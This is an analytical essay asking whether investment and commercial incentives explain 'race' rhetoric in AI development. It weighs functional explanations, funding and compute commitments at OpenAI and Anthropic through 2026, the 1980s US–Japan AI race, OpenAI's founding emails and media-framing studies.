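# Do investment and commercial incentives explain race rhetoric in AI development?

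## What is race rhetoric, and what would explain it?

Race rhetoric, or race framing, describes artificial intelligence (AI) development as a contest with rivals, a finish line or a lead to defend, and serious consequences for losing. Executives, investors, officials and researchers use it, usually about one of two contests. In the company race, AI companies compete for capability, customers, staff and capital. The China race is the claim that the United States and China are competing for AI supremacy and that one of them will win.

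One example of the company race comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The undated essay *The AI Race* quotes it as arguing that holding back while others advance "could result in a world that is less safe", and presents this as Anthropic's reason for giving up a safety commitment. The quoted phrase doesn't use the word "race", but the argument includes rivals, a lead and the consequences of losing. Rhetoric about the China race is usually more forceful. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, attended Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and the next day ran a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." Transformer's article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* opens with this advertisement.

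A Hoover Institution paper (2026) distinguishes "two barely controlled AI races", one among perhaps five companies and one between the two superpowers. Speakers often switch between the two without distinguishing them.

Many of the people who talk this way also make money from AI, and American companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres. Investment and commercial opportunity are therefore an obvious possible explanation. Other possible explanations are national security and a set of beliefs about artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as capable people), along with the politics that goes with those beliefs. Researchers' professional identity may also matter, since scientists like to be first.

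### Talk and conduct

Racing means speeding up, or accepting more risk, because a rival might get ahead. This is different from describing AI development as a race, and Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) were the first to examine the difference systematically, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They assessed the risks of the race narrative alongside those of an actual competitive race, including an incentive to cut corners on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. They also considered what researchers could do about these dangers, and looked for other ways to describe the rush to build powerful AI that might encourage collaboration.

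They wrote about the consequences of race rhetoric and left its cause mostly open. But in the abstract, written in late 2017, they said the rhetoric "also reflects real shifts in strategy", as industry research groups competed for a limited pool of talented people and states such as China announced goals of global leadership. On that account, which does not mention capital, people talked of a race partly because they saw one starting.

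A company can race without saying so, for example by shortening a round of testing because a competitor is about to launch, and it has good reason to keep quiet about that. Hagendorff (2019) thought something similar had already happened, writing in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* that, whatever the public language, a race had "long since established itself" in less public discussion and in practice.

People can also describe a race when the supposed rival is not racing. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued this about China in a 2025 passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). He wrote that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the existing race to AGI is mostly among American companies. He called the story of a US-China race for global dominance a fiction from the start. This is in some tension with the "real shifts in strategy" described in his earlier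 paper. The two statements are consistent only if a government can aim for leadership in AI without racing for dominance. That is plausible, but it means that whether there is a race depends largely on how broadly one defines the word. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) are more cautious, writing in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

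In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum described three conditions that they thought unlikely in an actual race to AGI. Governments were investing relatively little in cutting-edge systems, talent still moved between leading labs and countries, and developers released many of the most capable models with open weights, which let anyone download and run them. These conditions are stronger evidence against a race between states than against one between companies, since companies also compete by hiring away each other's staff.

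Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that people may say they are racing, and go fast, without being in an arms race, because going fast may not be good for them even on selfish grounds. What people say, what they do, and whether the payoffs reward doing it are therefore separate questions, and money could explain what they say whatever the answers to the other two.

Talk of a race can also change behavior. A Foreign Affairs (2019) article argued that the real danger was the perception of a race, which would prompt every country to rush unsafe systems into use. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (June 2026), an essay collection from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, argues that the framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.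 If that is right, the claim that people talk of a race because there is one could be false of the early years and true later.

### Four questions

"Why is race talk so common?" therefore runs together several questions that may have different answers.

- Where did the framing come from? Somebody had to reach for it before it was common.
- Why did it spread? By 2026 the speakers were a varied group. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump ("WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta on the need to "slow geopolitical rivals", and a congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. Zuckerberg has a company to protect. The commission did not.
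- Why does it take this form, a race with a winner, when other descriptions were available?
- Why does it persist?

Form is the easiest of these to overlook. A Lawfare article points out that the race metaphor assumes a finish line, and that the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan made this explicit by comparing AI with the space race. The race could be framed differently. Chatham House (2023) imagined one in which countries would compete on open institutions, the rule of law and economic equality, but observed that the notion of a race makes such a conversation difficult.

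The goal of the race has also changed. According to Transformer, influential people around the Biden administration saw it as a race to AGI. They believed the first country to get there would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival could challenge it again. Several of Trump's officials doubted that AGI was near. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Policy on chip exports changed along with the definition, but people kept using the word "race". Commercial interest seems able to explain a race to sell American products abroad, but it is much less clear that it explains why anyone spoke of a race before then.

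### Why a benefit is not yet an explanation

Critics of race rhetoric commonly point out who gains from it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the arms-race framing "a critical asset for US AI firms". Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) adds that many prominent promoters stand to gain through investments, looser rules and influence, and that some cite the Chinese threat while pushing recommendations that benefit them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes the strongest claim, that officials and AI firms use national-security rhetoric strategically to hold off regulation. Only this last claim is directly about why people use the rhetoric, since a firm can benefit from it without having sought it.

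A functional explanation accounts for why something exists or persists by how it benefits someone. Philosophers debated when such explanations work in a dispute about Marx, and their arguments apply well here. G. A. Cohen, who defended functional explanations, also gave the clearest example of how they fail. In his example, ten communities have no religion, and each is close to falling apart for lack of one. A prophet visits them all, but only one accepts the teaching. It survives, and the other nine perish. The surviving community did need a religion, but its need doesn't explain its conversion, because its members converted only because they liked the prophet's looks.

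Cohen still thought it reasonable to propose a functional explanation before knowing the mechanism. If factories in some industry grow when growth would cut costs, and not otherwise, then the savings probably explain the growth, whether managers planned it or competition eliminated the smaller factories. Jon Elster argued in *Marxism, functionalism, and game theory* (1982) that Marxists should give up functional explanation. He held that in practice one has to specify the whole feedback loop, in which behaviour produces a benefit and the benefit then keeps the behaviour going. Otherwise the benefit might be an accident, or some third factor might produce both the behaviour and the benefit.

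Elster's demand seems the right one for race talk, because Cohen's factory example relies on many cases, and here there is one technology, a handful of leading companies and two countries. There could also be a third factor. Rapid progress in AI could attract investors and, separately, convince people that the stakes are enormous. Money and race talk would then rise together without either causing the other.

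In this feedback loop, a company head would describe AI development as a race, and an investor would then put in money or a legislator would drop a rule. The company would grow, giving its head a larger audience and leading others to copy the pitch. Such a loop can explain why race rhetoric spreads and persists, but not why anyone first used it, since it had not yet brought anyone a benefit. Money can explain the origin only if someone foresaw the gain and used the rhetoric to get it.

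Race rhetoric is strategic when the speaker picks the words for their effect. Transformer repeats a *New Yorker* report about a pitch that Sam Altman of OpenAI made to American intelligence officials in 2017. Altman warned them that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to match it. One official later concluded that this was a "sales pitch". The case suggests strategic use, but the conclusion is the official's, and Altman may have believed the claim as well as profited from it.

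The simplest alternative explanation is that people who use race rhetoric believe it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Axios reporters who found that senior figures in the Biden administration were blunter about beating China in private than in public. People who use a line only for its public effect tend to be blunter in public. This is decent evidence that the officials were sincere, but only weak evidence about executives.

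Another possible explanation is selection, in which investors fund people who already believe in the race, so nobody has to lie or change their mind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay "Situational Awareness" in 2024, warning that the free world's survival depended on beating China in AI. Shortly afterwards he launched a hedge fund that, according to Transformer, now manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. This sequence suggests how capital can reach people with a particular conviction and leave them with more influence than equally sincere people who lack it, though it doesn't show that he wrote the essay to raise the fund. Selection works the same way in Cohen's communities, where a later traveller would meet only believers because belief had kept them alive, even though no one had converted in order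 to survive.

So sincerity does not refute a money explanation, and profit does not prove one.

### Four tests

Four kinds of evidence can help to separate these possibilities.

| Test | What would favour money | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Race talk appears or swells once investment arrives, or once speakers start to seek it | Race talk is already common among people with little money at stake |
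| Differences between companies | Each company's version of the race matches what it sells and needs | Companies with opposed interests say the same thing, or companies with the same interests disagree |
| Differences between countries | Companies abroad talk the same way when they seek large private investments | Companies abroad raise comparable sums without race talk |
| Statements against interest | Speakers drop the framing when it starts to cost them | Speakers keep to it at a cost, or disown it while it still pays |

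Whether race rhetoric came before or after investment is mainly evidence about how the rhetoric began. If the rhetoric came first, investment could still have spread it from a few specialists to everyone else. People also pitch to investors before they receive money, so rhetoric that precedes an investment may still be intended to attract it.

Comparing companies is better for explaining the form that race rhetoric takes. Nvidia, which sells AI chips, calls export controls (government limits on selling advanced chips abroad) "misguided" and says that America "wins" by sharing its technology with the world. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants tighter controls so that China does not build powerful AI first. Each position suits the company that holds it, and both are about winning. Commercial interest could well explain why they disagree about export controls without explaining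 why they both talk about winning. Amodei's position also follows from his stated beliefs about AGI. When a speaker's beliefs would lead to the same words, a match with commercial interest is only weak evidence that the interest explains them.

China is the most natural foreign comparison, but an imperfect one. Chinese AI developers have raised far less capital than American ones, so if they didn't use race rhetoric, weaker financial incentives could explain that about as well as culture or politics. Chinese companies that badly need private investors but pitch them without race rhetoric would be more informative.

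Statements against interest are the best check on strategic use, because someone who says a thing only for gain should stop when the gain stops. They are a much weaker check on selection, because a true believer whom investors picked out will go on believing even when it is against their interest. It can also be hard to show that a statement was against the speaker's interest. Elster, in *Ulysses and the Sirens*, complained of a "gimmick" by which Marxists manipulate the time perspective until any pattern turns out to serve capitalism, and a cynic about AI companies could do the same. When heads of leading AI companies called for slower progress in September 2026, a cynic could answer that a general slowdown protects whoever is ahead. That may be true, but the cynic has to say which company gains, how and how soon, and name a statement that would have counted as evidence against this explanation.

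## How much money reached AI companies, and by what routes?

Whether race talk followed money depends partly on when the money came. The published figures are easy to misread because people use "investment" to mean at least three things. Money raised is what a company has received. Money promised is what an investor has agreed to pay later, often only if the company meets certain targets. A valuation is the price of a share at the latest sale multiplied by the number of shares. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic raised $65 billion in a round that valued it at $965 billion.

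### From pledges to ChatGPT

OpenAI's founders announced in December 2015 that their backers had pledged $1 billion to what was then a non-profit. Most of that money never arrived, and OpenAI later said it had received less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Its leaders decided that they needed far more computing power than donors would pay for, so in 2019 they set up a company that could take money from investors but capped their returns. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, and OpenAI agreed to run its systems on Microsoft's cloud service.

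The sums grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Two months later, Microsoft announced a further investment in OpenAI over several years, which press reports put at $10 billion. Microsoft promised $13 billion in total and had paid $11.6 billion of it by September 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that Amazon invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 through notes that convert into shares.

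### The rounds of 2025 and 2026

By 2025 a single round could exceed everything Microsoft had promised OpenAI.

| Date | Company | Announced money | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | OpenAI | up to $40 billion | $300 billion |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | $13 billion | $183 billion |
| January 2026 | xAI | $20 billion | about $230 billion |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30 billion | $380 billion |
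| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | $852 billion |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion | $965 billion |
| June 2026 | SpaceX (listing) | $75 billion | $1.77 trillion |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | $15 billion | $1.25 trillion |
| November 2026 | Anthropic (listing and private sale) | $119.5 billion | $1.5 trillion |

Anthropic's valuation rose about eightfold in fourteen months, from $183 billion in GIC's *Anthropic raises 13B Series F at 183B post money valuation* (2025) to the figure reported on the eve of trading in Oreskovic's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

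Some of the announced money has only been promised. OpenAI described its $122 billion as committed capital, and Amazon's $50 billion share began with $15 billion, with the rest depending on conditions. In April 2026 Amazon promised Anthropic up to $25 billion and paid $5 billion of it, while Google promised up to $40 billion and paid $10 billion (The Deep Feed, 2026). A month later Anthropic (2026) announced its $65 billion round, which included $15 billion that cloud companies had already promised (Quartz, 2026). The April and May headline figures add up to $130 billion, but that sum counts the $15 billion twice. Anthropic had raised $65 billion, and another $50 billion still depended on targets.

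In the November listing, Anthropic and some existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. Anthropic received about $91.6 billion of that and the shareholders received the rest, according to Anthropic (2026). The company also sold $26.0 billion of shares privately to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. All seven buyers make chips or rent out computing capacity, so they profit when AI companies buy more of either.

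SpaceX bought xAI, Musk's AI company, in February 2026, but investors in its June listing were also buying a rocket and satellite business. How much of the $75 billion counts as AI investment is therefore a matter of judgement.

OpenAI, which has put off its own listing until at least 2027, raised less in November than it had wanted. At the start of October, it was seeking $30 billion in a bridge round that could value it at $1.4 trillion (Dina, *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round*, 2026). A month later, Reuters, citing a source, reported that it had raised $11 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation (*OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*, 2026). By 12 November, the total had reached $15 billion at the same valuation, according to 24/7 Wall St. (*OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, 2026).

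The largest cloud and internet companies spend more than any of these funding rounds raised. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta together had roughly $400 billion in capital spending in 2025, mostly on data centres and their equipment. In February 2026, they planned to spend about $650 billion that year.

This spending overlaps with the AI companies' own commitments, so adding the two would overstate the total. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Other companies build the data centres and Anthropic rents them. The same building can therefore appear as a cloud company's capital spending, an AI company's commitment and, for the chips inside,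 Nvidia's revenue.

### How fast revenue grew

Companies usually quote annualised revenue, which is roughly a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Anthropic's was about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and over $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026). Because Anthropic was growing so fast, its annualised revenue at the end of 2025 was about twice its actual revenue for the year, which was nearly $4.6 billion.

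Quarterly figures are more reliable. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic took in $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17 billion in the third. Quarterly growth fell from about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to about 47% in the third, and may have slowed further within the third quarter. If July brought in a twelfth of $65 billion, August and September averaged about $5.8 billion each, about 7% more than July.

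Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, but $94 billion of that was an accounting charge, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The charge arose because the notes that Anthropic would have to convert into shares became more valuable as the company's valuation rose. Its operating loss in the third quarter, which excludes this charge, was $567 million.

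OpenAI grew too, though it now trails. Its third-quarter revenue rose about 50% to around $10 billion, according to Blake's *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (2026). It also cut its annualised revenue figure from about $70 billion to $50 billion, partly because of different accounting, which suggests how much these numbers depend on the accounting method. The figure was still about $50 billion at the end of November, and quarterly performance was nearly 20% below OpenAI's projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

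### What each commercial route rewards

Subscriptions are the most familiar commercial route, or way of turning AI capability into money. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee regardless of use, so the company does best with many subscribers who keep paying and don't use the product too heavily. A well-known name helps, and a model slightly behind the best can still sell. Anthropic earned $6.9 billion from subscriptions in the first nine months of 2026, about a fifth of its revenue. Subscriptions have mattered more to OpenAI, where business customers didn't provide more than half of revenue until the third quarter.

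Most of Anthropic's money comes from businesses that pay by usage. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) puts this revenue at $26.3 billion over the same nine months. It depends on a fairly small group of customers. According to Sacra, the 11,900 that each spent at least $100,000 over the past year accounted for 74% of revenue. Many of them can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic therefore has an incentive to have the best model available now for valuable jobs, such as writing software, and to keep prices low. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

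Cloud partnerships are more complicated. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, rent computing capacity to it, buy its models and compete with it. Some of what they invest returns to them as rent. OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft is similar. When the two companies renegotiated it in October 2025, Microsoft ended up with about 27% of OpenAI, and OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. This route rewards AI companies that are likely to become very large cloud customers.

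Chipmakers earn more as total spending on computing rises, whichever AI company comes out ahead. In November 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, with about 93% coming from data centres. Nvidia has also bought shares in Anthropic, which uses its chips.

Defence contracts have so far been small compared with other sources of money. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $184 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. A company might still want a defence contract to gain the government's confidence and win larger contracts later.

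A public listing lets anyone buy a share of a company's future profits. It raises money for the company and lets employees and early investors sell their shares. Investors pay more for companies they expect to grow. Buyers valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, about 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue, a price that makes little sense unless that revenue grows a great deal.

### Anthropic's 14.8 gigawatts

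A compute commitment is a contract to buy computing capacity over future years. The buyer owes the money whether or not revenue arrives. According to Randall, who cites The Information, Anthropic agreed to $517 billion of these commitments in the eleven months to August 2026, covering 14.8 gigawatts of data centre capacity. That capacity is equivalent to roughly the electricity output of fifteen large nuclear reactors, and the price works out at about $35 billion per gigawatt.

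Reuters found a nearly identical total, $518 billion over a decade with six partners, in a draft of Anthropic's listing documents, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). About 80% of that is either non-cancellable or owed regardless of how much Anthropic uses. The Google contract is an example: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that in the later public filing, the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft alone came to $276.2 billion.

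One reason companies sign such contracts is price. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on capacity bought at short notice, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year deals. Another reason is lead time. Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue the capacity will bring. The company may lose customers to competitors if it buys too little, or be unable to pay if it buys too much. He said Anthropic plans for a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects.

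Anthropic's filing of 10 November listed $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, most of it for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). This total doesn't measure quite the same thing as the earlier $517 billion, since it includes more leases and deals signed after August. Not all of it is firm. A filing eight days earlier gave a total of $895.4 billion, of which about $213.8 billion was for arrangements that Anthropic could still leave or whose conditions had yet to be met. That left around $680 billion in firm commitments.

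### How much growth the obligations require

According to the filing, Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months from October 2026 and $451.6 billion in total by the end of 2030. After the first year, payments average roughly $117 billion a year. Its third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is about $68 billion.

Revenue at its present level would not quite cover next year's commitments, let alone salaries and other expenses. In the second quarter, Anthropic took in about two dollars in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing. The table shows how fast revenue would have to grow to keep that ratio, and how fast it would have to grow just to match the payments.

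| Period | Committed payments, per year | Growth needed to match them | Growth needed to earn twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $71 billion | about 2% a quarter | about 32% a quarter |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $117 billion | about 21% a year | about 53% a year |

(The second row assumes steady growth from the third quarter of 2026.)

These rates are well below the 47% by which Anthropic's revenue grew in its last quarter, a pace that would more than quadruple it in a year. But growth is harder to sustain at a much larger size. To earn twice the later payments, Anthropic would have to average $234 billion a year in revenue, about three and a half times its present rate. The estimate may be too high, because Anthropic can leave some of the contracts, or too low, because it will probably need capacity that it hasn't ordered yet.

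Anthropic reported $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and the November share sales added about $118 billion before fees. Together these would cover its committed payments for more than two and a half years with no revenue, if it spent on nothing else. After that, it would depend on revenue from customers or new money from investors.

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come from customers as of June, just over 1% of what it has since committed to spend. The company has been offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year deals with minimum payments. It told prospective shareholders, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," but also warned that it expected its growth rate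 to decline.

Such plans can shrink. In November 2025 Sam Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, but a few months later the company told investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. The smaller sum is still twelve times its annualised revenue.

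## Did race talk come before the money?

In the early 1980s, more than thirty years before OpenAI existed, Americans were already describing AI as a race, and the rival they feared was Japan. Private investors had put very little into AI by today's standards, and much of the money at stake was public.

### The race with Japan

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry, which many people credited with the country's post-war growth, announced its Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1981. The ministry planned to spend ten years developing new kinds of computers and the AI software to run on them. In *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, Garvey (2018) puts the budget at $500 million and points out that the project included no plans for commercial products.

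The Japanese planners had consulted Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist known for expert systems, programs that imitate the judgement of specialists such as doctors or chemists. Feigenbaum spoke at the Tokyo conference where they announced the project, praised its prospects and called for more international collaboration. He then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about the threat from Japan.

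In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*. They argued that knowledge would soon matter more than natural resources, that Japan had to dominate computing because it had few resources, and that its Fifth Generation computer project was a bid to become "the dominant industrial power in the world". *The great race*, an August 1983 review in the Christian Science Monitor, reports their estimate that the United States was two to three years ahead but "squandering our lead at the rate of one day per day", which meant they thought it was standing still. They wanted a national laboratory for knowledge-based AI. The reviewer also described the competition as a race, recommending the book to anyone interested in "this crucial race".

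This is race framing in the full sense, and it came from a field that needed money. The Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, had cut its AI funding in the early 1970s because researchers had not delivered what they promised. Garvey argues that Feigenbaum found a substitute for such promises, since funders who no longer believed that Americans would build intelligent machines might still fear that the Japanese would. Garvey treats this as a deliberate plan to revive the field. That may be right, but Feigenbaum could also have paid for his own tour because he was worried.

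The United States responded with two large programmes. The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) was a research consortium that companies paid for themselves. The Strategic Computing Initiative was a DARPA programme that spent about $1 billion over a decade. In Garvey's account, both followed within months of the book. *Strategic Computing* (Roland 2002), a history of the DARPA programme, gives dates that suggest both started earlier. William Norris, the chairman of the computer maker Control Data, gathered eighteen industry leaders to discuss a consortium in early 1982, partly because of warnings from Michael Dertouzos of MIT. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, finished his first proposal that September. So the book prompted neither programme, although Feigenbaum's earlier warnings may have contributed. The book mattered more for selling the DARPA programme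 to Congress, where legislators took Feigenbaum's testimony seriously.

### A rival to suit the audience

DARPA kept changing the rival it named to justify its AI plan, while the proposed budget stayed roughly the same. Kahn's proposal of September 1982 asked for between $648 million and $730 million over six years. It cited competition with Japan, which had overtaken American makers of memory chips within a decade, and called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". Kahn's superiors wanted a stronger military case. His next draft, in May 1983, replaced Japan with the Soviet Union and put the cost of the first phase at $689 million. The published plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), opens with "certain critical problems in defense" and proposes spending about $600 million in its first phase. When DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, spoke privately with members of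 Congress, he again named Japan as the rival.

Cooper and Kahn had both visited Japan and come back thinking that the Japanese were far behind in AI and taking the wrong approach. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later admitted. He said he had gone to Japan specifically to gather material for this argument. The argument worked, and President Reagan signed the funding into law on 8 December 1983.

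This is unusually direct evidence of strategic race rhetoric, but Cooper may have been more worried in 1983 than he later remembered. Garvey notes that after the Japanese project disappointed, many American computer scientists claimed they had never taken it seriously. Cooper's recollection also came afterwards, and it makes him look shrewd.

Money better explains why Cooper talked about Japan than why Congress listened. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, complained to Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. "Look what they have done to us in the automotive industry," he said, and he urged the agency to spend substantially more than the $50 million it had requested for the first year. Battista had no research grant to protect, and he was generalising from industries in which American companies had lost to Japanese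 competitors.

Roland compares DARPA's choice to President Kennedy's in 1961. Kennedy's science adviser suggested a programme to desalinate sea water, which could have helped people all over the world, but Kennedy chose the moon landing because it was better politics. At DARPA, Kahn thought that better computing research would bring benefits nobody could specify in advance. He was probably right, but Cooper didn't think he could sell that to Congress. The comparison may help explain why advocates of AI funding might prefer to describe AI development as a race.

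### Who gained from the alarm

Computer scientists gained most directly. DARPA funded the programme on top of its existing computing budget, so nobody in the field had to lose a grant for someone else to get one. Many computer scientists mocked Feigenbaum as "chicken little" and doubted that DARPA could build what it had promised, but they applied for the money anyway. Garvey quotes someone at a conference on the programme who considered it "already a success" because "We've got the money."

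Businesses gained too. Start-ups such as Thinking Machines and Teknowledge won contracts, as did the aerospace company Martin Marietta, which had never done this kind of research. Nineteen companies had joined MCC by the time it opened in September 1983, and members put $300 million into it over the next eight years. In 1984, Congress helped such consortia by cutting their potential antitrust damages by two-thirds.

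The alarm also spread to Europe. Britain started a $500 million programme called Alvey, and the size of the American programme inspired a European one, ESPRIT, worth $1.5 billion over five years. By then, a country that wanted to spend on AI could point to American spending as well as Japanese. Garvey (2020), in *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race*, describes the episode as a global arms race that lasted more than a decade.

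These were large sums for computer science but tiny by the standards of 2026. Before adjusting for inflation, the DARPA programme spent about as much in ten years as Anthropic took in every five or six days in the third quarter of 2026. Race talk can therefore arise without investment on today's scale. But the 1980s are a poor example of race talk among people with nothing to gain, because many of those who talked loudest were raising money.

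### OpenAI's founders and Google

OpenAI's founders also talked of a race before they had much money, although their rival was a company. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator, the start-up investor he ran, might begin "a Manhattan Project for AI", with the technology belonging to the world through some kind of non-profit. Tech Emails, an archive of business correspondence, lists the message among the exhibits in Musk's lawsuit against Altman. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, the journalist Andrew Marantz says comparisons with the Manhattan Project were a "constant thread" in the arguments for creating OpenAI.

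The amounts were small at first. In February 2016 Altman asked Musk for $20 million a year for three years. OpenAI had no product to sell, and its founders wrote more about power than about profit. One message to Musk read, "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship. So do we", referring to Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In 2017 two of the co-founders objected to Musk's terms for a new company because he might end up with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*.

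These emails are decent evidence that the founders believed in the race, since they wrote them with no public audience in mind. The evidence is imperfect because Altman hoped that Musk, who was already worried about Google, would pay for the project. The record is also selective, consisting largely of messages that one side or the other thought would help in a lawsuit.

The need for much larger sums came later. In a timeline written to answer Musk's claims, OpenAI (2024) says research progress convinced its leaders in early 2017 that they "would need billions of dollars" for computing power. Musk agreed, writing in an email, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it" (quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business*, 2024).

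In this case race talk came before the investors, and it may have led the founders to seek money. Someone who believes that Google is about to build AGI, and that Google must not get there first, needs resources comparable to Google's. The founders had a rival in mind in 2015, decided in 2017 that they needed billions of dollars, and took their first billion from Microsoft in 2019.

### The 2017 pitch

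Altman began telling American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" in the same year that OpenAI decided it needed billions. Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, which summarises the *New Yorker*'s reporting, adds that he made the claim repeatedly, and that when officials asked for his source he replied, "I've heard things." *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme.

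The timing fits a money explanation well. Altman named Google as the rival when he wrote to Musk, who feared Google, and China when he needed billions from the government. DARPA's officials had switched between Japan and the Soviet Union in much the same way. Speakers can honestly stress different rivals to different audiences, and Altman may have worried about both, but he apparently couldn't support his claim about China.

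China published its national AI plan in July 2017, and Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to China from that year. Futurism and Kanchwala give only the year 2017 for Altman's pitch, so it could have come before or after the plan. If it came after, Altman may have exaggerated a worry officials already had. If it came before, he was raising the concern earlier than most of Washington. In either case, the plan was a public document about leading the world in AI by 2030, not a secret project to build AGI.

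The pitch also seems to have failed. OpenAI's billions came from Microsoft and later investors rather than from the intelligence budget. So early success with this pitch can't explain why talk of a China race became so common afterwards.

### Attempts to count race talk

Anecdotes like these can show that somebody used race rhetoric at a certain date, but not how common it was. *Mainframes*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, was the first serious attempt to measure this. CSET's researchers searched more than 4,000 English-language articles that Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs published between 2012 and 2019. They looked for a "competition frame", meaning any description of AI development as a race between two or more governments or companies.

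The number of articles using the competition frame rose over the period because journalists wrote more about AI overall. The share of AI articles using the frame peaked in 2015 and then fell.

The researchers also sorted uses of the frame by purpose. Most explained the state of the world, but a growing share argued for some change or criticised the frame itself. In the United States, the people most often linked with arguing for change came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department. So even before 2020, companies were prominent among those who used race rhetoric to persuade, but so were parts of the government.

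Three specialised outlets are a narrow sample. A larger follow-up, *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), searched 7.9 million articles published by 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020. Of these, 125,567 mentioned AI. The researchers recorded 1,702 uses of the competition frame, making it the most common of the four they studied, ahead of killer robots, a world without work, and an economic gold rush.

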